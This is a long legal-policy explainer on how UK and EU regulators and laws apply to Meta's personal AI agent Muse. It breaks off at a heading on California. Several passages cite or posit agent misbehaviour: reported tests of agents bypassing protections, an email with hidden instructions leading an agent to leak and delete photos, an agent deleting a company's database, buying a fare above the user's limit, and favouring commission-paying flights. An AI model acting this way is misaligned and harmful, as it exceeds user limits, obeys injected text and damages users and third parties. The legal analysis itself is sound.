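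Muse compares prices, shops, books trips and manages appointments. Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026) lists Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer, easyJet and Trainline among its British partners. Users can link their accounts with some partners so that Muse can look up a booking or repeat an order, while with others Muse browses the shop's website. These partnerships reduce the risk that a shop will block the agent, as Amazon did in September. Muse is available only to adults and is free, with optional paid plans.

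Meta says Muse asks for approval before important steps, such as buying something or sending an email. In a British version of the flight errand, with a £300 limit and a £900 fare, Muse should wait for approval before it pays. But the CMA advises people to check an agent's approval settings when they sign up and regularly afterwards, which suggests users can loosen at least some of these controls.

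### What the regulators said before the launch

The ICO was the first to comment, when its technology director, Richard Nevinson, said on 8 October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). The ICO had also asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests in which agents had reportedly bypassed protections and reached outside systems. Neely (2026) notes in *AI agents* that these were enquiries and that the ICO had not found anyone in breach.

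On 30 October all four regulators issued a joint statement through the DRCF listing the laws that already apply to personal agents, including competition, consumer, data protection, online safety, payments and cybersecurity rules. They wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility of organisations that deploy it" (quoted in KBY Technologies, *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents*, 2026). The word "deploy" fits a shop with a chatbot better than it fits Muse, which Meta provides and a private individual uses. The ICO removed this doubt on launch day by saying that Meta is responsible "like any organisation developing or deploying AI agents".

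The regulators then wrote to the Chancellor, two other cabinet ministers and the Minister for AI, in a letter the DRCF (2026) published on 16 November. According to KBY Technologies, which relied on two published accounts of the letter, the regulators named three risks: fraud, personal data going where users would not expect, and misleading recommendations or decisions. They expect a company to check before launch whether its agent needs a licence, to leave users in control, and to repeat its checks whenever it changes the product. Banks and telecoms companies that make deals with agent providers keep all their duties to customers who act through an agent.

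The letter also included a complaint that, although some firms had engaged early, engagement had "not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). That sentence does not name a company. Meta had told the CMA about its British plans several weeks before the launch, which was enough time to revise its terms but not to settle harder questions. The ICO's six-week call for evidence, for instance, which was meant to shape guidance and a statutory code on agents, opened on 8 October and closed only a few days before Muse arrived.

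The regulators had sounded less confident about existing rules in April, when the DRCF said that agents were outpacing oversight and blurring liability, consent and user control, according to MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026). This is consistent with the October statement, because a law can apply to agents and still suit them badly. How well the existing rules suit agents varies a good deal between consumer law, data protection and financial regulation.

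### Consumer law: Meta's claims and Meta's terms

Earlier in 2026 the CMA published guidance on how businesses that use AI agents can comply with consumer law. Its main point is that the same rules apply whether or not a business uses an agent. The business must still treat people fairly, use fair terms, and not mislead them or leave out important information.

In its statement on the day of the launch, the CMA (2026) said that the provider of a personal agent must explain the agent's risks and limits at sign-up, and again when the user makes a choice that depends on them, such as giving the agent more access or freedom to act. The controls must be easy to use. The terms must match both the advertising and what the agent actually does, without "surprises for the consumer about where responsibility lies" if something goes wrong. The CMA's reason is that the supplier will always know far more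 than its customers about how the agent works and fails.

Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to decide that a company broke consumer law without first going to court, and to fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion, so the theoretical maximum fine is around $20 billion. The CMA can also order a company to compensate its customers.

The CMA has not used those powers against Muse. After talks with the CMA, Meta changed its terms "to make them fairer for consumers", and the talks continue. The CMA describes these as changes Meta made following discussions, although Radar Digital's headline calls them "required". The CMA did not say which clauses changed, publish a comparison of the two versions, or formally approve the product.

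This secrecy also affects the providers of similar agents, which the CMA expects to reach Britain within months. They would learn a lot from seeing which clauses it thought unfair. And users who read Muse's new terms cannot tell which protections the regulator secured and which Meta would have offered anyway.

Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance in the parties' rights, to the consumer's detriment. Courts ask whether a company dealing fairly could have expected the consumer to agree to the term in a real negotiation. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, even if they ticked a box to accept it.

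Suppose a British user pays £20 a month for an agent whose terms resemble Cursor's. The agent's terms make the user solely responsible for whatever it does and cap the provider's liability at six months' fees, or £120. (The price and terms are invented, not Muse's.) The agent buys the £900 ticket without asking, and the user loses £600.

A British court would probably ignore the clause on sole responsibility. A company that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill and cannot contract out of that duty. Anything the company told the consumer about the service also becomes part of the contract if the consumer took it into account when signing up. So if the provider had advertised that its agent always asks before buying, the user would only have to prove that the agent did not ask, not that the provider had tested it carelessly.

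It is harder to predict whether the cap would be enforceable. The Act does not let a company limit its liability to less than the consumer paid for the service, but a higher cap can be enforceable if it is fair. The provider could say that it cannot insure every purchase for £20 a month. The user could reply that an unwanted purchase is a shopping agent's most obvious failure, and that few people would knowingly accept a £120 cap on liability for it. The user has the better argument, at least where the agent ignored a limit that the provider had promised to respect. PocketOS, as a business, could not have relied on any of these consumer rules.

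The claim could be weaker if the user had switched off approvals or was on a free plan. With approvals off, the provider could say that the agent worked as described, and the dispute would move to how clearly the settings screen had explained the risk. On a free plan, some of these rights might not apply, because the Act's quality standards for digital content generally cover only content that the consumer paid for, directly or as part of a package. The Act's rules on services might still help, but it is unsettled whether an agent is a service or digital content, and whether handing over personal data counts as payment. The rules against unfair terms and misleading claims protect free users too.

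### Data protection: the people who write to the user

To book the flight, Muse might search the user's email for travel dates and find a message from a friend who says she cannot travel until her chemotherapy ends. The friend has no account with Muse and may never have heard of it.

The UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) places the main duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. People who handle data for purely personal or household purposes are exempt, so the user does not become legally responsible for the friend's data by connecting an inbox. The exemption does not cover a company that provides the tools. Meta designs how Muse reads, stores and reuses messages, and those are a controller's decisions, although Meta could argue that it merely follows the user's instructions. A sole trader who connects a business inbox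 is probably a controller too.

Because the friend has not consented, Meta needs another lawful basis for using their data. The most plausible is legitimate interests, which requires that Meta has a real purpose, that it needs the data for that purpose, and that the friend's own interests do not outweigh it. A quick search for travel dates could well pass this test. Keeping the message for months, or using it to train a model or choose advertisements, would be much harder to justify.

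The friend's chemotherapy adds a difficulty, because health data needs an additional legal ground, usually explicit consent, which the user cannot give on the friend's behalf. Email services have carried such messages for decades without much trouble, mostly because they deliver the text without acting on its meaning, whereas an agent has to interpret the text to be useful. It is difficult to see how any agent that reads an inbox can fully satisfy this rule as written. The ICO's planned code would be a good place to address the problem.

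The ICO seems aware of the problem. Its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) records that it told Meta before the launch that "users and the wider public" must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. The wider public includes a friend who has emailed a Muse user. Meta would normally have to tell people when it obtains their data from someone else, unless that would take disproportionate effort. Writing to everyone who has ever emailed a Muse user probably would, so Meta would likely publish a notice instead, but few of the people it concerns will look for it.

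Other duties are easier to build into the software. Meta must assess high-risk uses of data before it begins them and collect no more data than the task needs. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) compares agents to employees, who should see only the information they need, and notes that excessive permissions also help attackers. If hidden instructions in an email caused Muse to forward the friend's message to a stranger, Meta would normally have to report the breach to the ICO within 72 hours of learning of it.

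Meta has also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the ICO can examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as Muse develops. This could reveal problems long before a formal investigation would. Meta has reasons to cooperate, because the ICO can legally demand information and fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The ICO has not said whether it will publish what it learns.

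Existing law may not always be enough. According to Neely, the ICO acknowledged in October that current ways of training AI models make it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and said it was raising the matter with the government.

### When help with money needs a licence

Financial regulation works differently, because companies need a licence, which the FCA calls authorisation, for particular activities. The FCA warned on the day of the launch that calling a company a technology provider does not exempt it, according to The News International's *Meta’s Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026). *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) lists payment services, financial promotions, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may need authorisation.

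A single agent could move in and out of these categories within one conversation. The table shows how the ordinary rules apply to some tasks a user might give an agent like Muse.

| Task | Likely legal category |
|---|---|
| Explain how index funds work | Information, which needs no licence |
| Read the user's bank statements and recommend a particular fund | Investment advice |
| Encourage the user to buy a fund whose manager pays the agent's provider | Financial promotion, and perhaps advice as well |
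| Show balances from two banks on one screen | Account information, a payment service |
| Tell the user's bank to send £300 to an airline | Payment initiation, also a payment service |
| Find a loan for the ticket and pass the application to the lender | Credit broking |
| Type a card number into the airline's checkout page | Probably none, because the airline takes the payment, but the point is not settled |

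The flight errand may therefore stay outside financial regulation if the agent uses a card but require a licence if it uses a bank transfer. The user might not notice any difference or know which method the agent chose.

The rules on advice cause the most argument. Aveni, which sells AI software to financial firms, explains that the test depends on the activity, not the technology. A recommendation can count as regulated advice if it concerns a particular investment and is presented as suitable for the person. The test is wider for companies without authorisation, and can cover an opinion on the merits of buying a particular share even if it is not tailored to anyone.

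The FCA nevertheless maintains that people who use general-purpose AI are not receiving regulated advice. The lawyer Fatchett (2026) disputes this in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* The FCA's view is easier to defend for a chatbot with no information about the user. A personal agent may have read the user's payslips, rent payments and messages about a new baby. If it then names a fund, its answer looks a lot like a personal recommendation, even with a disclaimer. Albu reports that the FCA itself finds these questions complex where a model relies on personalised context.

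There is a reasonable case against drawing the line too widely. Many people cannot afford a financial adviser, and Aveni warns that a broad or hasty rule could stop firms from offering cheaper help. There is demand for such help. Research for the FCA's Mills Review, a study of AI in retail finance, found that around a fifth of UK adults may be likely to use AI that acts by itself within goals they have set. The review recommended considering whether the current boundary still suits agents (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Sheldon Mills, who led it, told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority, and asked the government to examine whether models such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under the regulator's rules (PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*).

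Important protections for users depend on whether the agent's provider needs a licence. Customers of an authorised firm can take a dispute to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. If the provider needs no licence, users cannot complain to an ombudsman about the provider, although they can still complain about their bank. A provider that needed a licence and did not get one may have committed a crime. For activities such as investment advice, the customer can also usually cancel the agreement and recover money paid under it.

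The FCA wants banks to work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept its payments at all. Signed mandates could help with part of this.

### What this approach does well and whom it leaves out

In the eleven weeks between Muse's American and British launches, the regulators agreed on a joint position, Meta rewrote some of its terms, and the ICO secured regular reports. Parliament could not have passed a statute so quickly, and a statute drafted before September might have described a different kind of product. Broad duties such as fairness cover new products without amendment.

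That advantage is smaller in finance. Parliament defines which activities need a licence, and the FCA can interpret those definitions but cannot change them. Flexible rules can also be hard to follow. Companies that met the regulators told the DRCF that data protection requirements take a long time to work through, and that start-ups and sole traders especially need clearer guidance. Meta can discuss its terms with the CMA for weeks, while a five-person company with a similar agent would probably have to guess how the rules apply.

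Compensation is a more serious weakness. The regulators can punish Meta, but a user who wants £600 back will usually have to claim it personally. English law makes this easier by letting consumers sue in their local court, and the small claims procedure covers most disputes up to £10,000 without requiring a lawyer. But the user has to prove what the agent did, and the provider holds most of the records. The friend with cancer could claim for distress if Meta misused her data, but her claim would be harder because she would first have to find out that Muse had read her message.

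Small losses spread across many users are especially hard to recover. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the UK Supreme Court blocked a data protection claim on behalf of some four million iPhone users, largely because each user would have had to prove damage. Britain allows opt-out class actions for breaches of competition law but not for breaches of consumer or data protection law. The CMA's power to order compensation could fill part of this gap if the CMA chooses to act, since one decision could cover every affected user. The regulators have set up an online form for reporting problems with Muse and other agents, which may help the CMA spot a pattern but does not resolve individual claims.

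Tom Loosemore, who helped set up the Government Digital Service, praises the regulators but points out that they are concerned with consumers. No senior figure in government, he notes, has published a position on agents that use public services for citizens. He fears that rules written for shopping will then apply to public services by default, and that the companies behind the agents will shape those rules.

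An agent's mistake can do much more harm in a benefit claim than in a flight booking. Suppose an agent enters the wrong monthly earnings for someone claiming Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit. The claimant may receive too little to pay the rent, or too much and have to repay the excess, since the government can recover overpayments even from people who were not at fault. A traveller who dislikes how one airline handles agents can choose another, but a claimant has nowhere else to apply. The government would have to decide whether agents may log in for citizens, how they should identify themselves, and who corrects the record after a mistake. The CMA's advice to shoppers, to start slowly and check the settings, would not settle any of these questions.

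## The EU's AI Act and product liability law applied to a personal agent

Meta launched Muse in the European Union on 7 December 2026, thirteen days after its British launch. Unlike Britain, the EU has a general AI statute. It also has a new directive on defective products that treats software as a product. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) suggests using the agent to book a ski weekend in the French Alps or find handmade gifts in Berlin. According to GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026), the European version, like the British one, is for adults only and has a free tier and approval steps.

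### Classifying Muse step by step

The AI Act has no separate category for agents, so Muse must first qualify as an AI system. The Act's definition closely follows the OECD's and covers systems that produce outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with each part of the definition and concludes that they meet all of it. The European Commission's official Q&A page, *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, also treats the existing definitions as sufficient.

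Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had warned that the definition might not capture agents' autonomous actions. But an agent that picks a fare and tells a browser to click "pay" has made a decision, and the words "such as" leave the definition's list of outputs open, even though the listed outputs sound more like text than actions.

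Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name, even for free. Meta is therefore the provider of Muse. Private use does not make someone a deployer, so a person who books a holiday with Muse is neither provider nor deployer and has no duties under the Act. A wedding photographer who lets Muse answer customers is a deployer, but this changes little in practice because most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems.

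As Nannini and colleagues explain, the Act regulates an agent and its underlying model separately, and different companies may be responsible for them. In the PocketOS case, Anthropic would be responsible for the model and Cursor for the agent. AAIF, an industry body, warns that a model developer's compliance work does not cover an agent that another company builds on the model. Muse runs on Meta's own model, Muse Spark, which Meta (2026) called its most capable to date, so Meta has to comply with both sets of rules.

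According to Cooley, the 2026 amendments give the AI Office, a part of the Commission, exclusive power to supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A company that develops both an agent and its model will therefore have a single AI regulator for both, except in some fields, such as financial services, where national authorities keep their role. National authorities will still mainly supervise agents built on another company's model, so two similar agents could have different supervisors.

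### When a personal agent becomes high-risk

Apart from its bans, the Act's strictest rules apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because of its use. The uses listed in Annex III of the Act include selecting job candidates, scoring borrowers and deciding who gets public benefits, but not shopping or booking flights.

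Whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act depends partly on whom it works for. A bank's system that scores loan applicants is high-risk, but an agent that helps an applicant fill in the bank's form is not doing the scoring. Similarly, when a job seeker uses Muse to write an application, Muse is not evaluating candidates.

Suppose a family in Lyon advertises for a nanny, receives forty applications and asks Muse to choose the best five. Selecting job candidates is on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The family has no duties under the Act because it is acting privately, but that exemption does not cover Meta.

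Whether Meta is responsible depends on Muse's "intended purpose", which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system counts as high-risk. This applies especially where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's advertising suggests otherwise.

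Meta advertises that Muse "takes tasks and projects off their plate", which excludes very few uses. Hiring a nanny is a foreseeable project for a family, and an agent that can read an inbox can rank applications. Taken literally, the draft would make Muse as a whole high-risk unless Meta clearly and consistently ruled out such uses.

Asking the family to approve the shortlist would not help Meta avoid the high-risk classification. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft treats human involvement as irrelevant to classification, because the Act already requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Splitting the work between several agents would not help either. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons points out that components that jointly influence a decision have to be assessed as one system.

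Meta could invoke the Act's exemption for some systems on the list that do only preparatory or narrow procedural work. But the exemption never covers systems that profile people, and ranking job candidates usually involves profiling. Meta could also argue that the guidelines are wrong. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

A small business can face heavier legal duties than the family. If Meta clearly excluded recruitment from Muse's intended uses and a café owner set it up to filter job applications, the owner could become the provider of a high-risk system by changing its purpose. The owner would then have to produce technical documentation for software they did not write and cannot inspect.

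### Which duties apply now

Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply. By October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

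| Duty | Original date | Date after the 2026 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
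| Rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Meta may gain more than a year from the delay. Cooley explains that a high-risk system lawfully on the market before the deadline can stay there without meeting the new rules until its design changes significantly. So even if Muse is high-risk, the version on sale in November 2027 could be exempt when the rules take effect the following month. The exemption may not last long, because providers update their agents often, but replacing the underlying model could easily lead to a dispute about whether the design had changed significantly.

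Disclosure will probably matter more to outsiders than any other duty already in force. If Muse exchanges messages with a hotel receptionist, Meta must design it so that the receptionist knows Muse is an AI system, unless that is obvious. It is less clear how the duty applies when Muse drafts an email that the user approves and sends under their own name, because the receptionist is then dealing with a person, but that person may have read the message only briefly.

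The European Commission considers the bans on manipulation and exploitation particularly relevant to agents. They could apply if an agent pressured a confused elderly user into a ruinous purchase. They are less useful against an agent that quietly favours flights that earn its provider a commission, because the ban on manipulation requires both significant harm and a distorted human decision. An extra €50 on a fare is unlikely to count as significant harm, and if the agent chooses the flight without consulting the user, there is no human decision to distort.

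Meta has to keep technical documentation for the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. The Act classes the most capable models as posing "systemic risk", and presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Muse Spark is very likely above that threshold. The Commission adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive in this classification. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.

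A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these duties and covers the risks of autonomous behaviour. Meta refused to sign it in July 2025, so the company would have to show another way that it complies. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be about $6 billion based on Meta's 2025 revenue.

The Commission calls its views on agents "only preliminary". It is seeking outside technical help to evaluate the safety and security of agents, and may develop further measures "if need be". Companies therefore have little official advice on how an agent that takes hundreds of small steps should meet rules written for AI systems in general.

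### Whether "intended purpose" suits an open-ended tool

The AI Act takes its method from product safety law, in which a manufacturer says what a product is for, tests it for that purpose and sells it with instructions. This works for a lift or a system that sorts X-rays, but a personal agent has no comparable purpose until its user gives it a task. It may also later gain new tools, remember past conversations or pass work to other agents.

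Nannini and colleagues summarise earlier research that finds agents fit poorly with the Act's assumptions, particularly that a system has a fixed level of risk and each company has a fixed role. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded that the planned technical standards would probably not deal fully with the risks from agents. Nannini and colleagues themselves argue that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace, because the provider can no longer show that the system people use behaves like the one it tested.

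The Commission's draft sensibly addresses part of this criticism. It makes the provider of an open-ended agent either meet the high-risk rules or actually exclude high-risk uses. Meta could program Muse to refuse to rank job applicants, which would be far more convincing than a sentence in its terms. The family in Lyon would lose a useful service, but the applicants would no longer depend on a ranking they could not see.

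But sorting systems by subject misses many of the ways agents do damage. An agent with permission to delete files can wipe out a family's photo collection while freeing up storage space. The Act's list doesn't cover that, nor would it have covered the deletion of PocketOS's database. On the other hand, if a few users let Muse rank nannies, the draft would apply the high-risk rules to the whole agent, including its harmless searches for ski hotels.

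An agent's risk depends at least as much on what it can change, and whether anyone can reverse it, as on what it is used for. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to begin with a full list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. Legislators could reasonably start from actions too, for example by requiring confirmation before any agent deletes a large amount of data, whatever the task. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new law, but the annex would still list uses rather than dangerous actions.

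### Software as a product

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act gives an injured user no right to compensation. The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, provides that right and imposes strict liability.

The directive replaces one from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. The new directive clearly treats programs, apps and AI systems as products, whether they run on a phone or on a company's servers. The developer counts as the manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component, such as the model inside another company's agent, can also be liable. The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but not a free plan from a company like Meta. A free user therefore has the same rights as a paying one, which is less certain under British consumer law.

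The new rules cover products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Muse arrived two days too early, so the first European version seems to remain under the 1985 directive. A later version could fall under the new rules, because an update that substantially changes the product makes it a new product from that day. A small bug fix would not be enough, but giving Muse new powers over bank accounts could be, if this raised the risk in a way that Meta had not foreseen in its original assessment. GeekRadar reports that Meta plans to bring Muse to its AI glasses in the coming months, and there would be a good case for treating glasses that come onto the market with Muse as a new product.

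It is also unsettled whether each new customer of an online service receives a newly marketed product. For physical goods, EU law applies to each item separately, so two toasters of the same model can fall under different rules. Nobody manufactures a separate Muse for each new user, although each user gets their own virtual computer.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, its foreseeable uses, its ability to learn, the other products it connects to and its cybersecurity. A manufacturer remains responsible after the sale for faults caused by its own updates and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the product safe.

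Manufacturers can still escape liability through a defence that may matter for AI. It applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country in question has excluded this defence. It would not help them much if the defect left an agent open to attacks with hidden instructions, because researchers have warned about such attacks for years.

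### How the directive makes proof easier

Suppose a stranger sends a user an email with hidden instructions. The user's agent reads the email, copies twelve years of family photos to the stranger's server and then deletes the originals from the user's cloud storage. The agent's provider holds almost all the evidence.

The user must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the user presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Here the suspicious email and the time of the deletion would probably be enough. The provider might then have to produce the agent's logs and the results of tests for this type of attack, though the court can protect trade secrets.

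A court presumes that the product was defective in three situations:

- The provider fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The damage comes from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

The court also presumes the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. A further presumption, aimed at complicated technology, applies when proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure. The user then only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The provider can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

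The second presumption will be weaker until December 2027, because a provider cannot break the AI Act's high-risk rules before they apply to it. The main security duties in the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on connected products, also start that month. By postponing the AI Act's rules, the EU has delayed some of the help it gives to people who claim compensation.

The stranger's crime does not reduce the provider's liability if a defect in the agent contributed to the damage. The user's carelessness may reduce it, for instance if they switched off every approval step despite a clear warning. The provider cannot limit its liability towards the injured user by contract, so a cap like Cursor's would have no effect on this claim.

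### Deleted photos and an expensive ticket

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people do not use for work. The deletion of the family photos falls in the last group, but the leak does not. If the stranger had only copied the photos, the directive would not apply.

Even for deleted photos, the compensation may be small. A user who can restore everything from a free backup may have no financial loss. If a specialist charges €700 to recover the files, the user can claim that amount. If the photos are gone for good, most of the harm is emotional, and the directive leaves compensation for that to national law. The directive also excludes data that people use partly for work, so a photographer who kept family and client pictures together could have difficulty claiming for them.

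The directive does not cover the €900 ticket, however badly the agent failed, because nobody was hurt, no property was damaged and no data was lost. The user only lost money, which lawyers call pure economic loss, and the directive leaves that to other laws. Overspending also does not make an agent unsafe in the usual sense of the word.

| What the agent did | Product Liability Directive | Other main routes |
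|---|---|---|
| Deleted private photos | Covered, though the sum may be small | Contract with the provider; data protection law |
| Leaked private messages without deleting them | Not covered | Data protection law, including for distress |
| Ordered the wrong medicine and injured the user | Covered if a defect caused the injury | National negligence law |
| Bought a €900 ticket against a €300 limit | Not covered | Contract with the provider; possibly a refund from the bank |
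| Deleted a company's database | Not covered | Contract, often with a low cap |

This division is defensible for product liability in general, because a defective product can cause financial losses to very many people, and unlimited strict liability for all those losses would be hard to insure. But it suits shopping agents badly, because they are most likely to harm their users by losing them money.

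### What the withdrawn directive would have changed

The Commission had planned a second law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, which it proposed in September 2022. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have eased a difficult part of a negligence claim, linking a company's breach of its duty of care to the AI's output. If the claimant proved the breach and it had probably influenced the output, the court would have presumed the link. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

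In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it withdrew the proposal that October. Critics had considered the directive unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product liability rules. Axel Voss, who was responsible for the proposal in the European Parliament, objected that companies and victims would have to deal with differing national laws.

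Voss was right about the patchwork, but the proposal would have done little for the user with the €900 ticket. It covered non-contractual claims, and this user has a contract with the provider. It also let each country decide which losses a claimant could recover. It would have been more useful to those without such a contract, like the rental firms that lost their bookings when an agent deleted PocketOS's database.

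National laws differ widely in how they treat these outsiders. French law lets people claim for almost any loss caused by another's fault, including purely financial loss. The main German rule on negligence protects listed interests, such as health and property, but doesn't cover purely financial loss. With the same evidence, a car rental firm in Lyon might recover the value of its lost bookings while one in Cologne could not.

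The user can rely on contract law, which the EU has partly harmonised. Under a 2019 directive, digital services for consumers must match the provider's description and what a consumer can reasonably expect. This applies even when the user provides personal data instead of paying, unless the provider uses the data only to supply the service or obey the law. An agent that ignores a clear spending limit would probably fail this test. But the directive's remedies are a repair, a lower price or the end of the contract, and a discount on a €20 subscription does not cover a €600 loss. Compensation again depends on national law. Germany makes the claim easier by presuming that a party who broke a contract was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

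EU law also makes collective claims easier than British law does. Approved consumer organisations can sue on behalf of many users over defective products, data protection breaches and unfair contract terms. This is useful when a popular agent costs thousands of people €50 each. Countries differ on whether users have to sign up to be included.

### Data protection and automated decisions

Data protection law covers the leak that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. Under the EU's GDPR, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss if a company's breach of the regulation caused it. The Court of Justice has ruled that the harm doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, and that a well-founded fear that personal data will be misused can be enough. The user still has to prove actual harm, and a company with suitable security may not have breached the regulation.

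Article 22 of the GDPR generally protects people from decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly serious way. Companies can make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person has explicitly agreed, but must then let the person contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. A €900 purchase could count as such a decision, since it binds the user to a contract. But the rule fits people who are subject to someone else's decision much better than people who have delegated their own. The user asked the agent to decide, and a person at Meta who reviewed the purchase the next day could not make the airline refund the ticket.

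The nanny applicants are in that position. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same logic, Muse's shortlist could be the decision that rejects the other 35 applicants, even though the family makes the final choice. Meta would answer that it only processes the applications for the family. If so, the applicants might have no one to hold responsible, because the GDPR does not apply to private households. Courts would probably hesitate to accept this, but *SCHUFA* concerned a company that scored people as its business, and no court has extended the ruling to a personal agent.

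In November 2025 the Commission proposed relaxing Article 22 of the GDPR, so that companies could rely on a contract to justify an automated decision even where a human could have made the same decision. This would make automated services easier to offer, but it would also weaken one of the few EU rules that give people a right to reach a human.

GeekRadar reports that Muse's setting for improving Meta's models is on by default, although Meta says it excludes interactions that contain private messages. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object. Instructions to a personal agent are not public and may concern health, money or a job search, so Meta would find it harder to defend the same approach with Muse.

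### Consumer law written for human buyers

EU consumer law assumes that a person reads the screen and presses the button. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, a July 2026 paper by law professor Christoph Busch for the Brussels think tank CERRE, examines what happens when an agent does both. It cites estimates that agents could handle 10–20% of online purchases by 2030.

Before a consumer orders online, the shop must make them explicitly acknowledge that they will have to pay, normally by pressing a button labelled to that effect. Otherwise the order does not bind the consumer. If an agent presses the button on an airline's website, the airline has complied. If the agent books directly through the airline's computer system, there may be no button. The traveller could then argue that the €900 booking is not binding, and the airline would reply that the agent had acknowledged the payment on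 the traveller's behalf. Busch considers it unresolved whether an agent can do that.

Consumers who buy online can usually withdraw within 14 days, so many of an agent's mistakes are easy to correct. Someone whose agent orders the wrong headphones can send them back. But this right does not cover airline tickets, hotel bookings for fixed dates or food that spoils quickly, which are among the purchases companies most like to advertise agents for. An approval step is therefore most useful for purchases without a right to withdraw.

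EU law also restricts dark patterns, designs that trick people into choices they did not intend. CERRE points out that agents have no equivalent protection. A misleading product description or a hidden instruction could change what an agent buys, even if a countdown clock might not hurry it. Courts could treat such manipulation as an unfair practice against the agent's user, but the existing tests are based on how an average consumer would react, which is of little help if no consumer sees the page.

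Busch wants the EU to use its planned Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law for online markets, to confirm when contracts made by agents are valid. He also proposes that companies build consumer rights into the technical protocols agents use to trade. A seller's system could send a "no refunds" condition in a standard form, and the agent could refuse it or ask the user. This would be more reliable than depending on a model to detect the condition at the bottom of a page. But companies such as Google write these protocols and have their own interests in the sale, so a public authority would have to check which rights the protocols include.

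His third proposal is to regulate agents according to how they work. An agent that asks before every purchase needs fewer rules than one that buys without asking, and a marketplace with its own agent has a stronger incentive to favour its own products than an independent provider does. The rules would then depend more on the agent's powers and its provider's incentives than they do under Annex III. This would not settle who pays for the €900 ticket, a question Busch thinks existing law does little to answer. He argues that waiting is now riskier than acting too early, because the EU regulated the large online platforms only after they had become hard to change.

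## California's suit against OpenAI and the American mix of state and federal rules

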